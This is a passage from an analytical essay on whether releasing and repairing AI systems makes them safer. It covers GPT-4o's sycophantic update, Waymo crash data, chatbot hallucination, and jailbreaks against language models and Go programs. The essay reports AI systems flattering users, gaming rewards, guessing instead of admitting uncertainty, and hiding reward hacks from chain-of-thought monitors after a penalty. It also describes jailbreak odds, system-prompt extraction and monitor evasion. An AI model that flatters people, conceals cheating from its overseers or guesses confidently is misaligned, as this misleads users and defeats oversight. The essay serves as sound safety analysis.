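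This became a public concern in November 2026, when Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency (NSA) all had technology failures within about a week. The Associated Press, in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026), noted that organisations were racing to patch vulnerabilities found by AI and that these patches can cause other glitches. The US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to such patching.

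The link to hurried patching is much weaker for the other outages. Microsoft traced its failure partly to a "latent defect" in a network fix, but it had begun to deploy that fix in the summer, which hardly suggests a last-minute rush, and it said that AI was not the cause. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug. According to the Associated Press, the Trump administration saw "zero" indication that the outages were connected or that attackers had caused them. Hurried patching therefore has an official link to one of the five outages, and the cluster may be a coincidence.

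### Four ways to repair a model

A programmer who patches code can usually work out which inputs reach the changed lines and which other parts of the program depend on them. A language model computes every answer from billions of parameters, and its developer usually can't identify a few that cause a particular mistake, so the available repairs are less precise than a code patch.

| Repair | What the developer changes | How far it reaches beyond the reported case | What else it can disturb |
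|---|---|---|---|
| Further training | The model's parameters | To similar cases, with no clear boundary | Potentially any other behaviour |
| Changed instructions | The text that the model receives before each conversation | To every conversation in that product | Tone and behaviour in unrelated conversations |
| Added filter | A separate program that blocks some requests or answers | To whatever the filter recognises | Harmless requests that look similar |
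| Rollback | The version in use | To everything that the last update changed | Improvements that came with the update |

Further training is attractive because it can fix errors beyond the examples it uses. A model trained on a few hundred corrected answers about one tax rule may also get the rule right in questions that nobody has reported, or even in another language. But the same parameters also produce the model's other answers, so those may change too. When OpenAI trained ChatGPT to be more cautious, for example, the training also caused needless refusals.

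Training also tends to make a failure less likely without ruling it out. Even GPT-4's 82% improvement on requests for disallowed content left the failure rate at 18% of its original level. In the basic model of reliability growth, every repair is complete, and allowing for partial repairs greatly changes its predictions.

Suppose a flaw causes a failure once in 1,000 uses, and each repair lowers its rate by 90%. The first failure comes after about 1,000 uses and the next after another 10,000, because the flaw is now ten times rarer. The third takes another 100,000. After about 111,000 uses and three repairs, the flaw still causes a failure once in a million uses, whereas a complete repair would have removed it after the first thousand. More generally, if each repair leaves a fraction r of the flaw's rate, then after many repairs

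failure rate from that flaw ≈ r / ((1 − r)t),

where t is the number of uses so far. The rate of this single flaw falls only as 1/t, the slow pattern that large systems show when their flaws have widely varying rates. And this calculation is generous, since it assumes that the developer notices every failure and that the repairs add no new flaws.

Developers can rewrite a model's instructions, called the system prompt, much faster than they can train the model, and without changing its parameters. But the tendency that caused the failure remains in the model, and the fix works only to the extent that the model follows the new instructions. It doesn't help other products that use the same model with different instructions.

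A filter also leaves the model unchanged. Its main difficulty is that harmful requests are rare, so even an accurate filter can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a filter that blocks 95% of harmful requests and 0.5% of harmless ones would stop 95 of the 100 harmful requests in a million, but also about 5,000 harmless ones. The developer might reasonably accept this if the harm is severe enough, but the filter would cause more failures than it prevents.

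Something like this may have happened to Google's Gemini app in August 2026. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) collected complaints that, after an update late that month, the app refused harmless creative writing and even a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format. The app's average rating in Google's app store reportedly fell from 4.66 to 3.86 stars in the reviews that followed. User complaints and star ratings are weak evidence of how often a filter goes wrong. The AI Downside also cited a report that the filters still missed explicit images, but that report was dated 9 August, before the update, so it can't show whether the stricter version caught more.

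Rolling back to an older version has the most predictable result, because the developer already has experience with that version. But it fixes only faults that the older version did not have, and it works only while the developer controls the model. OpenAI could not have rolled back the copies of GPT-2 that people had downloaded.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

OpenAI needed several of these repairs in April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, made it sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong in unusual detail.

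To make such an update, OpenAI started from a model that had learned to predict text, trained it on examples of ideal responses, and then used reinforcement learning. In this last stage, the model writes responses to many prompts, and a combination of reward signals scores them for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. Training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update combined several changes, partly to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

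OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer, so rewarding their approval probably made the problem worse. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone. Harmful combinations are hard to test for, because even ten changes can be combined in more than 1,000 ways.

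The usual checks gave little warning. OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the release process included no test for it. OpenAI chose to trust the users' approval over the testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

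The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched usage and feedback over the weekend and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began rolling back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new problems. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first public statement on the case, OpenAI also promised changes to training and more guardrails.

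Accounts of the cause differed. Fortune reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had used a trick to extract the model's system prompt, compared it with the one in use after the rollback, and identified changes that could have caused the flattery. But OpenAI had rewritten the prompt as part of the repair, so the two would likely differ whatever the original cause. OpenAI's explanation, based on its own training records, is more convincing, although it was also provisional.

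In some ways, iterative deployment worked well here. OpenAI noticed a problem within days that its tests had missed, and it could reverse the update because it ran the model on its own servers. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so even a few days of bad behaviour could affect many people.

The case is weaker evidence that public deployment was necessary. Some of OpenAI's testers had sensed the problem before release, and a test for sycophancy might have confirmed it. The trial with a small number of users was misleading, because people often enjoy flattery and have little reason to report it. A fault that pleases users may therefore cause many failures before anyone complains.

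User feedback also helped create the fault. Here OpenAI also used it as a training target, while the argument for iterative deployment usually treats it as information about what needs fixing. A thumbs-up shows that a user liked an answer, not that the answer was good for them. More users would not have solved this problem, because their ratings would have had the same bias.

The desired behaviour was also clear. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, pointed out to Fortune that the company's published rules for its models had a whole section against sycophancy. OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process and allowing behavioural problems to block a launch even when metrics look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates before wider release. These changes are sensible, and they all shift the discovery of faults to before public deployment.

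### A penalty that hid cheating

OpenAI could see that the updated GPT-4o was behaving badly, but a repair can also make a fault harder to see. Google found this when a penalty changed part of a model's output that it was not meant to affect.

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains why this is useful for safety. Developers normally reward only the final answer, so the reasoning may contain signs of misbehaviour that the model has learned to keep out of its answers. An automated monitor can read the reasoning and flag anything suspicious. But if training also rewards reasoning that looks innocent, the reasoning becomes less reliable evidence of misbehaviour.

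Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a case of this from a small training run that was not part of any production model. The run penalized reward hacking, which means earning a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. By accident, the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning.

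Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent over the course of training, but signs of hacking in the solutions themselves became 26% more common, according to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026). The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

To convert these percentages into numbers of hacks, suppose the model hacked 1,000 tasks at the start and the signs of hacking in its solutions give a fair estimate of the total.

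| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Hacks not mentioned | 112 | 459 |
| All hacks | 1,000 | 1,260 |

On these assumptions, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by only about a tenth. The 61% fall in hacking-related words was therefore a very poor measure of how much the model was cheating, and a developer who relied on it would have wrongly concluded that the penalty was working.

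Google also looked at a comparable run in which it had hidden the reasoning, presumably from whatever was scoring the model. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in mentions. The increase in hacking may have had another cause, since a model can discover more shortcuts as training continues. The size of the effect could also be quite different in a large production model.

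The penalty was an accident, but a developer could easily add one on purpose, because someone who reads a model's plan to cheat might want to train it not to write such plans. Dragan and Popa (2026) used the case in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* to explain why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

When a code patch fails, an engineer can usually rerun the tests and see that the bug is still there. But training a model can change both the fault and the evidence of it, so if reported failures fall, the model may be failing less often or just less visibly. Google could tell the difference because it also examined the solutions. Any developer who trains on one measure of a fault needs another that wasn't used in training.

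### What survives when developers replace the model

A fix in ordinary code stays in place until someone changes that part of the program. Fixes to trained models are less likely to last, because developers keep retraining and replacing the models. OpenAI says it released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year, each involving new training on top of a pre-trained model. This process caused the GPT-4o episode, which was a regression because the earlier version gave more balanced responses.

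A simple calculation shows how much depends on the survival of old fixes. Suppose developers make F new fixes for each version, and a share s of the existing fixes survives each change of version. The number of working fixes then levels off at

F / (1 − s).

If developers make 100 fixes per version and 99% of the old ones survive each new version, the total number of working fixes approaches 10,000. If 90% survive, it approaches 1,000, and if half survive, it approaches 200. A developer that loses half its old fixes with each new model would gain more from keeping them than from finding new faults somewhat faster.

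Survival may well be higher than 50%, because developers can reuse much of what produced the old fixes. The training data is probably the most important part. Google DeepMind researchers tested this indirectly in June 2026 with two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. They took versions that had only learned to predict text and trained them on Google's standard collection of example responses (supervised fine-tuning), without later stages such as reinforcement learning.

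The resulting models behaved much like the finished products in tests of how often they answered harmful requests, refused harmless ones, made bad decisions in ethical dilemmas, and cheated at a programming task. The researchers were surprised to conclude that most of Gemini's safety-relevant behaviour came from the early training and the examples.

This is encouraging for premise 4. If a set of examples produces most of the desired behaviour, a developer can add corrected examples after each failure and reuse the whole set to train the next model. But the experiment compared training stages of the same model and didn't track individual fixes across versions. Training on a large set of examples could preserve a model's general character and still lose many narrow fixes. The researchers also warned that their result might not apply to other companies' models or to future versions of Gemini.

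Tests carry over to a new model even more easily. Developers can turn past incidents into evaluations and run them on every new version before release. A test shows when an old failure has come back so that someone can fix it again, though it doesn't preserve the original fix. In the calculation above, this raises s for every failure the tests cover. It doesn't help with failures that nobody has seen, and a developer who trains a model on the test questions can no longer trust a good score.

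New models can also improve for reasons unrelated to old fixes. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) relays a finding that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This counts against the idea that frequent replacement must make models worse, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from lessons learned in deployment. GPT-4's better scores in 2023 didn't show this either.

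Monitoring systems carry over too, because they are separate from the model, but they may not work as well on the next one. Cheng noted in the autumn of 2026 that Gemini 3.1 Pro had an unusually strong ability to control what it writes in its reasoning, stronger than any current model's. Such an ability could help a model hide misbehaviour from a monitor that reads its reasoning. Nobody knew Gemini 3.1 Pro had this ability when Google released it, because the benchmark that measures it did not yet exist.

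## Ordinary errors: driverless cars and chatbots

Iterative deployment should work best on errors that people come across by chance in normal use, notice quickly and survive. Wide use then reveals many failures, and the developer can fix their causes before the failures do much harm. Driverless car crashes nearly fit this description, since most are minor and the cars' sensors record them. Wrong answers from chatbots are far more common but much harder to notice.

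### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. It began as a Google project in 2009 and opened its driverless service to the public in 2020. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The table gives crashes per million miles, regardless of who was at fault.

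| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

At these rates, Waymo's cars had about 180 injury crashes, while human drivers would have had more than 1,000 over the same distance. Waymo's cars had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with an expected 58 for human drivers.

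The human figures cover passenger vehicles in the areas where Waymo operates, and come from police crash records and state estimates of miles driven. Waymo leaves out freeways, where it has driven relatively little, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate because, by a national estimate, people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to about 74%. Waymo doesn't make this correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those comparisons may understate its advantage.

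The size of the reduction in crashes depends heavily on the human benchmark. Waymo's cars had 0.86 injury crashes per million miles in Los Angeles and 0.67 in San Francisco, a modest difference. But the human benchmarks are 2.49 and 6.71, so the reduction is 65% in Los Angeles and 90% in San Francisco.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, reached a similar overall result without relying on Waymo's analysis. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) used crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. There were 64 in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had in the same places. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent. The advantage was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles, its cars did 4%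 worse than people.

I find this convincing evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers on the streets where they operate. Showing that iterative deployment reduces failures also requires evidence that their crash rate fell as the cars were used.

### Whether the rate fell as the miles grew

Waymo's headline figures suggest steady progress on serious crashes. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, found an 85% reduction over the first 56.7 million miles, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out of Arguments*. Waymo reported reductions of 92% at about 170 million miles and 94% at 220 million (Waymo, 2026). The latest figure is 95%.

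But these crashes are so rare that the trend depends on a handful of them. If the human benchmark stayed near 0.21, the percentages correspond to about two serious crashes in the first 57 million miles, a third crash by 170 million, and none after that. Even if the cars hadn't improved after 170 million miles, they would have had roughly a one-in-six chance of no serious crash in the next 100 million. Some recent cases may also be missing, because Waymo needs a police report before it can count an injury as serious.

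Injury crashes are a better guide because there are many more of them. Waymo reported 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers at 170 million miles, at 220 million and at 271 million. These figures are cumulative, but the last 100 million miles make up more than a third of the total, so the reduction over those miles must also have been close to 82%. IIHS found nearly the same reduction in the first 50 million miles, though with a different method.

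The injury rate relative to human drivers therefore seems to have levelled off early. This may still be an achievement, since Waymo was expanding into new areas such as Atlanta at the time. The levelling off also fits the theory of reliability growth, in which removing common flaws brings rapid early improvement and later gains come slowly.

Another possible reason is that other drivers cause many of the remaining crashes. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes instead of an expected 404. In front-to-rear collisions they had 88 instead of 169, and these now make up almost half of the total. Waymo doesn't publish who was at fault, but if human drivers rear-ended its cars in most of these collisions, better software can prevent only some of them.

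### How many miles rare deaths require

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because its cars haven't driven far enough for a statistically meaningful one. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, since n failure-free miles show a rate below 3/n at that confidence level. It estimates that 100 test cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

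In practice some deaths will occur, and the developer has to estimate a rate from them. The margin of error for x deaths is about 1.96/√x of the count, so a margin of 20% requires 96 deaths. At the human death rate, a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach that number, which would take the same 100 cars about 400 years. A safer fleet would have to drive further, because deaths would accumulate more slowly.

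An advantage of wide release is that a public service can drive many more miles than any plausible test programme. At Waymo's pace of about 4 million miles a week, 275 million miles take 16 months and 8.8 billion take 42 years. But Waymo would replace its software many times in 42 years, so the record would be an average across all those versions.

### A flaw that arrived with an update

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a school bus, then drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out. Drivers are supposed to wait, because children may be crossing. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, Waymo later traced the fault to a software update.

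Waymo's cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The update, first released on 20 August, changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users. As a result, the software could classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as an obstruction and move it off. This regression, like the flattery in GPT-4o, came from a combination of features.

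Waymo's first response was quick. Its monitoring picked up the September incident, engineers identified the cause in October, and the company updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. No collision had occurred. In December, Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo believed its cars now did better than human drivers in these situations.

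The violations continued, so the case is not a clear example of release and repair. In a letter that NHTSA published, the Austin school district counted 19 since the start of the school year, five of them after 5 November, when Waymo had assured it that the updates were in place. The total had reached 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

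That makes 14 violations in about 11 school weeks before 5 November and 10 in about seven school weeks after it, so the weekly number hardly changed. A few of the later violations may have involved cars still waiting for the update, and Waymo may have driven more miles in Austin. The rate per encounter with a school bus could therefore have fallen somewhat, but it clearly did not fall to zero.

An incident on 12 January shows how a failure can continue after one of its causes has been removed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, described it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car stopped correctly and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the bus. The November update was meant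 to stop cars from moving off to clear the way, but it couldn't correct a wrong answer from a person. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally at the same stop, so Waymo can break the law and still do no worse than the drivers around it.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair had been adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete. That could happen even if each encounter with a school bus had become safer, because the flaw was widespread for only about two months before the repair, while the period after it was much longer and the fleet was growing.

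NHTSA kept the total number of incidents confidential, so outsiders can't calculate the rate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March. That is encouraging, although the period includes the summer holidays and not every violation leads to a citation. Most likely, the first repair was incomplete and later ones worked better.

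### Where Waymo's safety came from

Public use helped Waymo find and fix flaws, as the school-bus case shows. It is much harder to say how much of the 82% reduction in injury crashes came from this process, because several other causes also contributed.

A computer doesn't drink or get tired. Kalra and Paddock cited figures in which alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes, distraction in 10% and fatigue in 2.5%. A driverless car has this advantage on its first day, before anyone has fixed any faults. Waymo also spent 11 years in development before opening its driverless service to the public, and it tests each new software version before release.

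Waymo also chooses where its cars drive. Quartz (2026) noted that they use only urban roads the company has mapped in advance, and the cities in its data have little snow. The human benchmark covers the same areas, so the comparison is reasonably fair, but the low rate may not hold on a snowy mountain road. If Waymo had released its cars everywhere at once, its record would probably be worse. Its success therefore supports limiting deployment at least as much as it supports deployment itself.

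Most of the advantage seems to have come early. The reduction in injury crashes was already about 80% in the first 50 million miles and has barely changed over more than 200 million further miles. Repairs may still have prevented new flaws from raising the crash rate or made it possible to move to new cities. Waymo's published figures don't show whether this happened, because they combine all versions of the software.

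Waymo also mentions a RAND study in which releasing cars slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting for much safer ones. This argument concerns premise 5 and doesn't depend on learning from use, because people benefit when a safer car replaces a more dangerous driver, even if the car never improves. It is a good argument for driverless taxis but harder to apply to a product that doesn't replace anything so dangerous.

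### Why chatbots guess

Some factual errors in chatbots have a cause that more users can't remove, even though hundreds of millions of people use these systems and any of them can report a mistake for developers to fix. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains this cause.

Their argument begins with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. A model that produced only correct statements could also be used to tell correct statements from incorrect ones, so producing them is at least as hard as recognising them. The researchers prove that, with some small corrections, a model's error rate in producing statements is at least twice its error rate in a matching recognition task.

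Some facts follow no pattern a model could learn. A model can't work out a person's birthday from their name, so the birthday has to appear in its training data, preferably several times. If 20% of the birthdays in that data appear only once, the theory predicts that a model that has completed only this first stage will get at least 20% of them wrong. The model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know".

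Later training could teach a model to say when it doesn't know, but most tests discourage this. They typically give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average if it guesses and none if it admits it doesn't know. Developers who choose models by their test scores will therefore tend to choose models that guess.

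Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and taking away t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If the probability of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points and guessing no longer pays.

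OpenAI's summary of the research gave an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Its o4-mini model answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined to answer 1%. The later GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined 52%. The error rate fell by almost two-thirds even though the newer model got slightly fewer questions right. OpenAI could have measured and rewarded declining to answer more often without releasing either model. User feedback might even have discouraged it, since people often prefer a confident answer to none.

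### Factual errors over time

Measuring a trend fairly requires using the same test at different times. In April 2025, OpenAI reported results from PersonQA, its test of questions about public figures. Its o1 model had given false information on 16% of the questions, while the newer o3 did so on 33% and the smaller o4-mini on 48%. OpenAI attributed o3's result to the model making more claims overall, both correct and false. More than two years of public ChatGPT use had not prevented the rise.

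NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, found something similar across ten leading chatbots, which repeated false claims from the news in 18% of its tests in August 2024 and in 35% a year later. Over the same period, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. The share of answered questions they got wrong therefore rose from about 26% to 35%. Roughly half of the overall rise from 18% to 35% came from answering questions they would previously have declined, and the rest from answering less accurately. The tests aren't a pure measure of ordinary errors, because the false claims change from one round to the next and some of the questions imitate people trying to spread misinformation.

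These results show that the rate of factual error has not fallen steadily with use, and that it depends heavily on how likely a developer makes a model to guess. They don't show that chatbots are getting worse in general. A newer model may answer far more questions correctly, and OpenAI's GPT-4 was more factual than its predecessor.

Chatbots still made many errors on ordinary questions in late 2026. Before the US midterm elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots on practical questions about voting. NPR reported in November that 14% of the answers from October were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic, which makes Claude, said some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on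 the website.

A single test can't show a trend, but this one illustrates two obstacles to fixing errors. A voter who receives the wrong deadline may not find out until it has passed, and may never connect the mistake with the chatbot. Election rules also change, so a developer has to keep correcting answers that were once right. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections. If the test prompted that work, people who knew the right answers found the errors by looking for them, much as in Firefox.

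### How to separate the causes

When a newer chatbot makes fewer mistakes, the improvement may come from user reports, a stronger base model, more testing before release, or a decision to answer fewer questions.

A developer could run an experiment to separate the effect of public deployment from other causes of improvement. The developer would train two versions of one new base model, one with corrections and examples gathered from public use and the other with material from staff and paid testers that cost the same to collect. The developer would then assign users to the two versions at random and have experts check a random sample of answers, counting errors and refusals separately. The difference between the versions would measure what public deployment had added. Running last year's model on the same questions would show how much of the improvement had come from everything else.

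This is practical for common errors. Detecting a fall in the error rate from 10% to 8% takes about 3,200 checked answers from each version (with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference). A large chatbot produces that many answers in moments, although checking them takes longer.

The same experiment is almost impossible with crashes. Detecting a 20% fall from Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles would require each version of the software to drive about 530 million miles, nearly twice the distance all versions combined have driven so far. Waymo could instead replay recorded traffic situations in simulation with different versions of its software, or compare rates of more frequent events such as hard braking. Both methods would give weaker evidence, because a simulation may not reproduce how other drivers react and hard braking is only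 loosely related to injuries.

### Why incident totals keep rising

The number of entries in AI incident databases grows with use, so the increase that skeptics often cite doesn't by itself show that AI systems aren't becoming safer. In October 2025, Waymo's cars drove about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA, and within months they were driving four million. At an unchanged crash rate, the added miles would raise the expected number of injury crashes from about 1.3 a week to 2.7.

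The way people report incidents also changes. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. Until the requirement changed in 2025, it covered incidents as minor as a car scraping its underside while entering a parking lot. IIHS removed about a quarter of the reports because they were not real crashes on public roads with the automation engaged. It judged only 22% of the remaining 736 serious enough for an ordinary driver to report to the police.

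IIHS identified 89 such crashes for Waymo, 50 for its former rival Cruise and 10 for Zoox, another robotaxi company. These counts don't show which company was safest, because only Waymo had published its driverless mileage. Companies have to report crashes to NHTSA but not the miles they drive.

Failure rates are harder to calculate from databases that cover AI in general, because these rely largely on news reports and have no common unit of use. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56% more than the year before. ChatGPT grew from about 100 million weekly users in November 2023 to 300 million in December 2024. If overall use of AI grew at a similar rate, recorded incidents per user fell. But that wouldn't prove that the systems had improved, because journalists report only a tiny share of failures and may lose interest in familiar ones.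 If a chatbot gives thousands of people the wrong voting deadline, the database may record one incident or none.

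## Attacks: jailbreaks and prompt injection

Attackers try to make a system fail, which changes what a failure rate means. The theory of reliability growth assumes that inputs arrive at random, but attackers choose theirs. When a developer blocks one attack, they look for another, and once they find an input that works, they can use it as often as they like. A weakness can add almost nothing to the failure rate in normal use and still be all that an attacker needs, as with the table flaw in Firefox.

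Jailbreaks come from the user. In a prompt injection, someone else hides instructions in material an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the system act against its user.

Attackers can also keep trying. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by a company that tests AI models, gives the chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons will break a model's safeguards. In November 2026 it was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If p is the chance per attempt and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

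1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once after about 50 attempts on Astra and 12 on Neon. Real attempts aren't independent. Variations on one idea tend to fail together, and a developer can suspend an account that keeps setting off alarms, but attackers learn from each refusal.

### Anderson's asymmetry

In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Anderson used a small calculation to explain why attackers have the advantage. Suppose a large product has a million bugs, and each takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. Paddy, an attacker with a day job, tests for 1,000 hours a year and finds about one bug. Brian, who defends the system with help from government and industry, gets 10 million hours of testing a year.

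Anderson wrote that Brian finds 100,000 bugs in that year. This seems to be a slip, because in 10 million hours Brian would find only about 10,000, and 100,000 would take about 105 million hours. But even if Brian has fixed 100,000 of the million bugs, a bug that Paddy picks at random from the original million has a 90% chance of still being open. If Brian has fixed a fraction f of the bugs, Paddy's average search becomes 1/(1 − f) times as long. Fixing a tenth lengthens it from 1,000 hours to 1,111. To make it 100 times as long, Brian would have to fix 99% of the bugs, which would take about 4.6 billion hours.

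The calculation favors the attacker because it assumes that every bug is equally hard to find. When some flaws are much easier to find than others, early repairs slow attackers down far more. In the earlier example of common, uncommon and rare flaws, fixing the flaws found in 10 million uses raises the average number of random tries per failure from 83 to about 1,000. Rediscovery rates also show that separate searchers find some of the same flaws. Anderson's argument is therefore strongest after the easy flaws have been fixed.

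He considered several ways to help the defender. If only 1% of the bugs matter for security, Paddy needs 100 volunteers, which helps a little. It helps more if one change removes many bugs at once, as Android's switch to safer languages did. The defender can also make the security-critical part of the system so small that people can find all its bugs. Whether either of the last two approaches works for AI depends on what a flaw in a trained model is like.

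### A stock of flaws or a region of inputs

Fixing a flaw in a browser's code stops every input that relied on it. But a tester who breaks a language model finds only an input that works, and the developer has to guess how many similar inputs would also work.

A language model has far too many possible inputs to check them all. If it reads text in units from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ different messages of just 100 units. If even a tiny fraction of those messages are jailbreaks, removing them one at a time will leave almost all of them in place.

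Repair can still work if each fix also blocks enough other attacks. If thousands of successful inputs depend on one weakness, and training on a few examples removes it, the model behaves much as if it had a modest number of flaws. But if the fix covers only inputs close to the examples, attackers can get around it with small changes. Researchers can distinguish these cases by training a system against an attack and then letting the attacker adapt.

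### Go programs retrained against attacks

Researchers have run this experiment on programs that play the board game Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) introduced an attacking program that beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, even though human amateurs could beat the attacker. In later tests, the attacker won 97% of games against a 2022 version of KataGo. Its method became known as the cyclic attack, after the ring of stones involved.

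KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions based on the attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, found that the retrained program defended well against the original attacker. They then trained new attackers, one of which used a different kind of attack to beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games, after training with 6% as much computing power as KataGo had used. The developer added examples of that attack and of a new cyclic one in February 2024. Another cyclic attacker still won 56% of its games against the May version, even when KataGo searched extensively before each move.

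Tseng and colleagues also tested a more sustained version of release and repair. They trained an attacker against KataGo, trained KataGo against that attacker, and repeated the cycle nine times. The final program lost only a few per cent of its games to attackers it had already faced, but did much worse against new ones.

| Attacker | Positions the program searched per move | Games the attacker won | Attacker's training compute, as a share of the program's |
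|---|---|---|---|
| The last in the series, trained after the final repair | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| New attacker, trained separately | 512 | 81% | under 5% |
| The same new attacker | 4,096 | 4% | under 5% |

The repairs had some effect, since the new attacker almost always lost once the program searched more deeply. But they didn't generalize well. Nearly all the reliable attacks were variations on the cyclic attack. People find these variations about equally easy to defend against, and a novice can learn to handle all of them from a short explanation, but KataGo had to learn each one almost from scratch. A version of the program with a very different neural network design still lost 78% of its games to an adapted attacker.

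I think this is good evidence that fixes to a neural network can fail to generalise even in favourable conditions. Go has a limited set of legal moves, the programs play far better than people, and robust play doesn't require refusing harmless requests. The test was harder than real life in other respects, because the attackers could practise without limit against a frozen copy, whereas a company can monitor its users and change its defences during an attack.

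Nine rounds may also have been too few. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing power, and thought that training against a large enough collection of attacks might produce a fully robust program. Finding the attacks was harder, and took 18 times as much computing power as training the defences. This favours public deployment, because the public supplies many kinds of attack at little cost to the developer.

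Later measurements on language models do not suggest that greater ability solves the problem by itself. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models' scores on a hard science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. Differences in ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. AISI thought the effort companies put into defences mattered much more.

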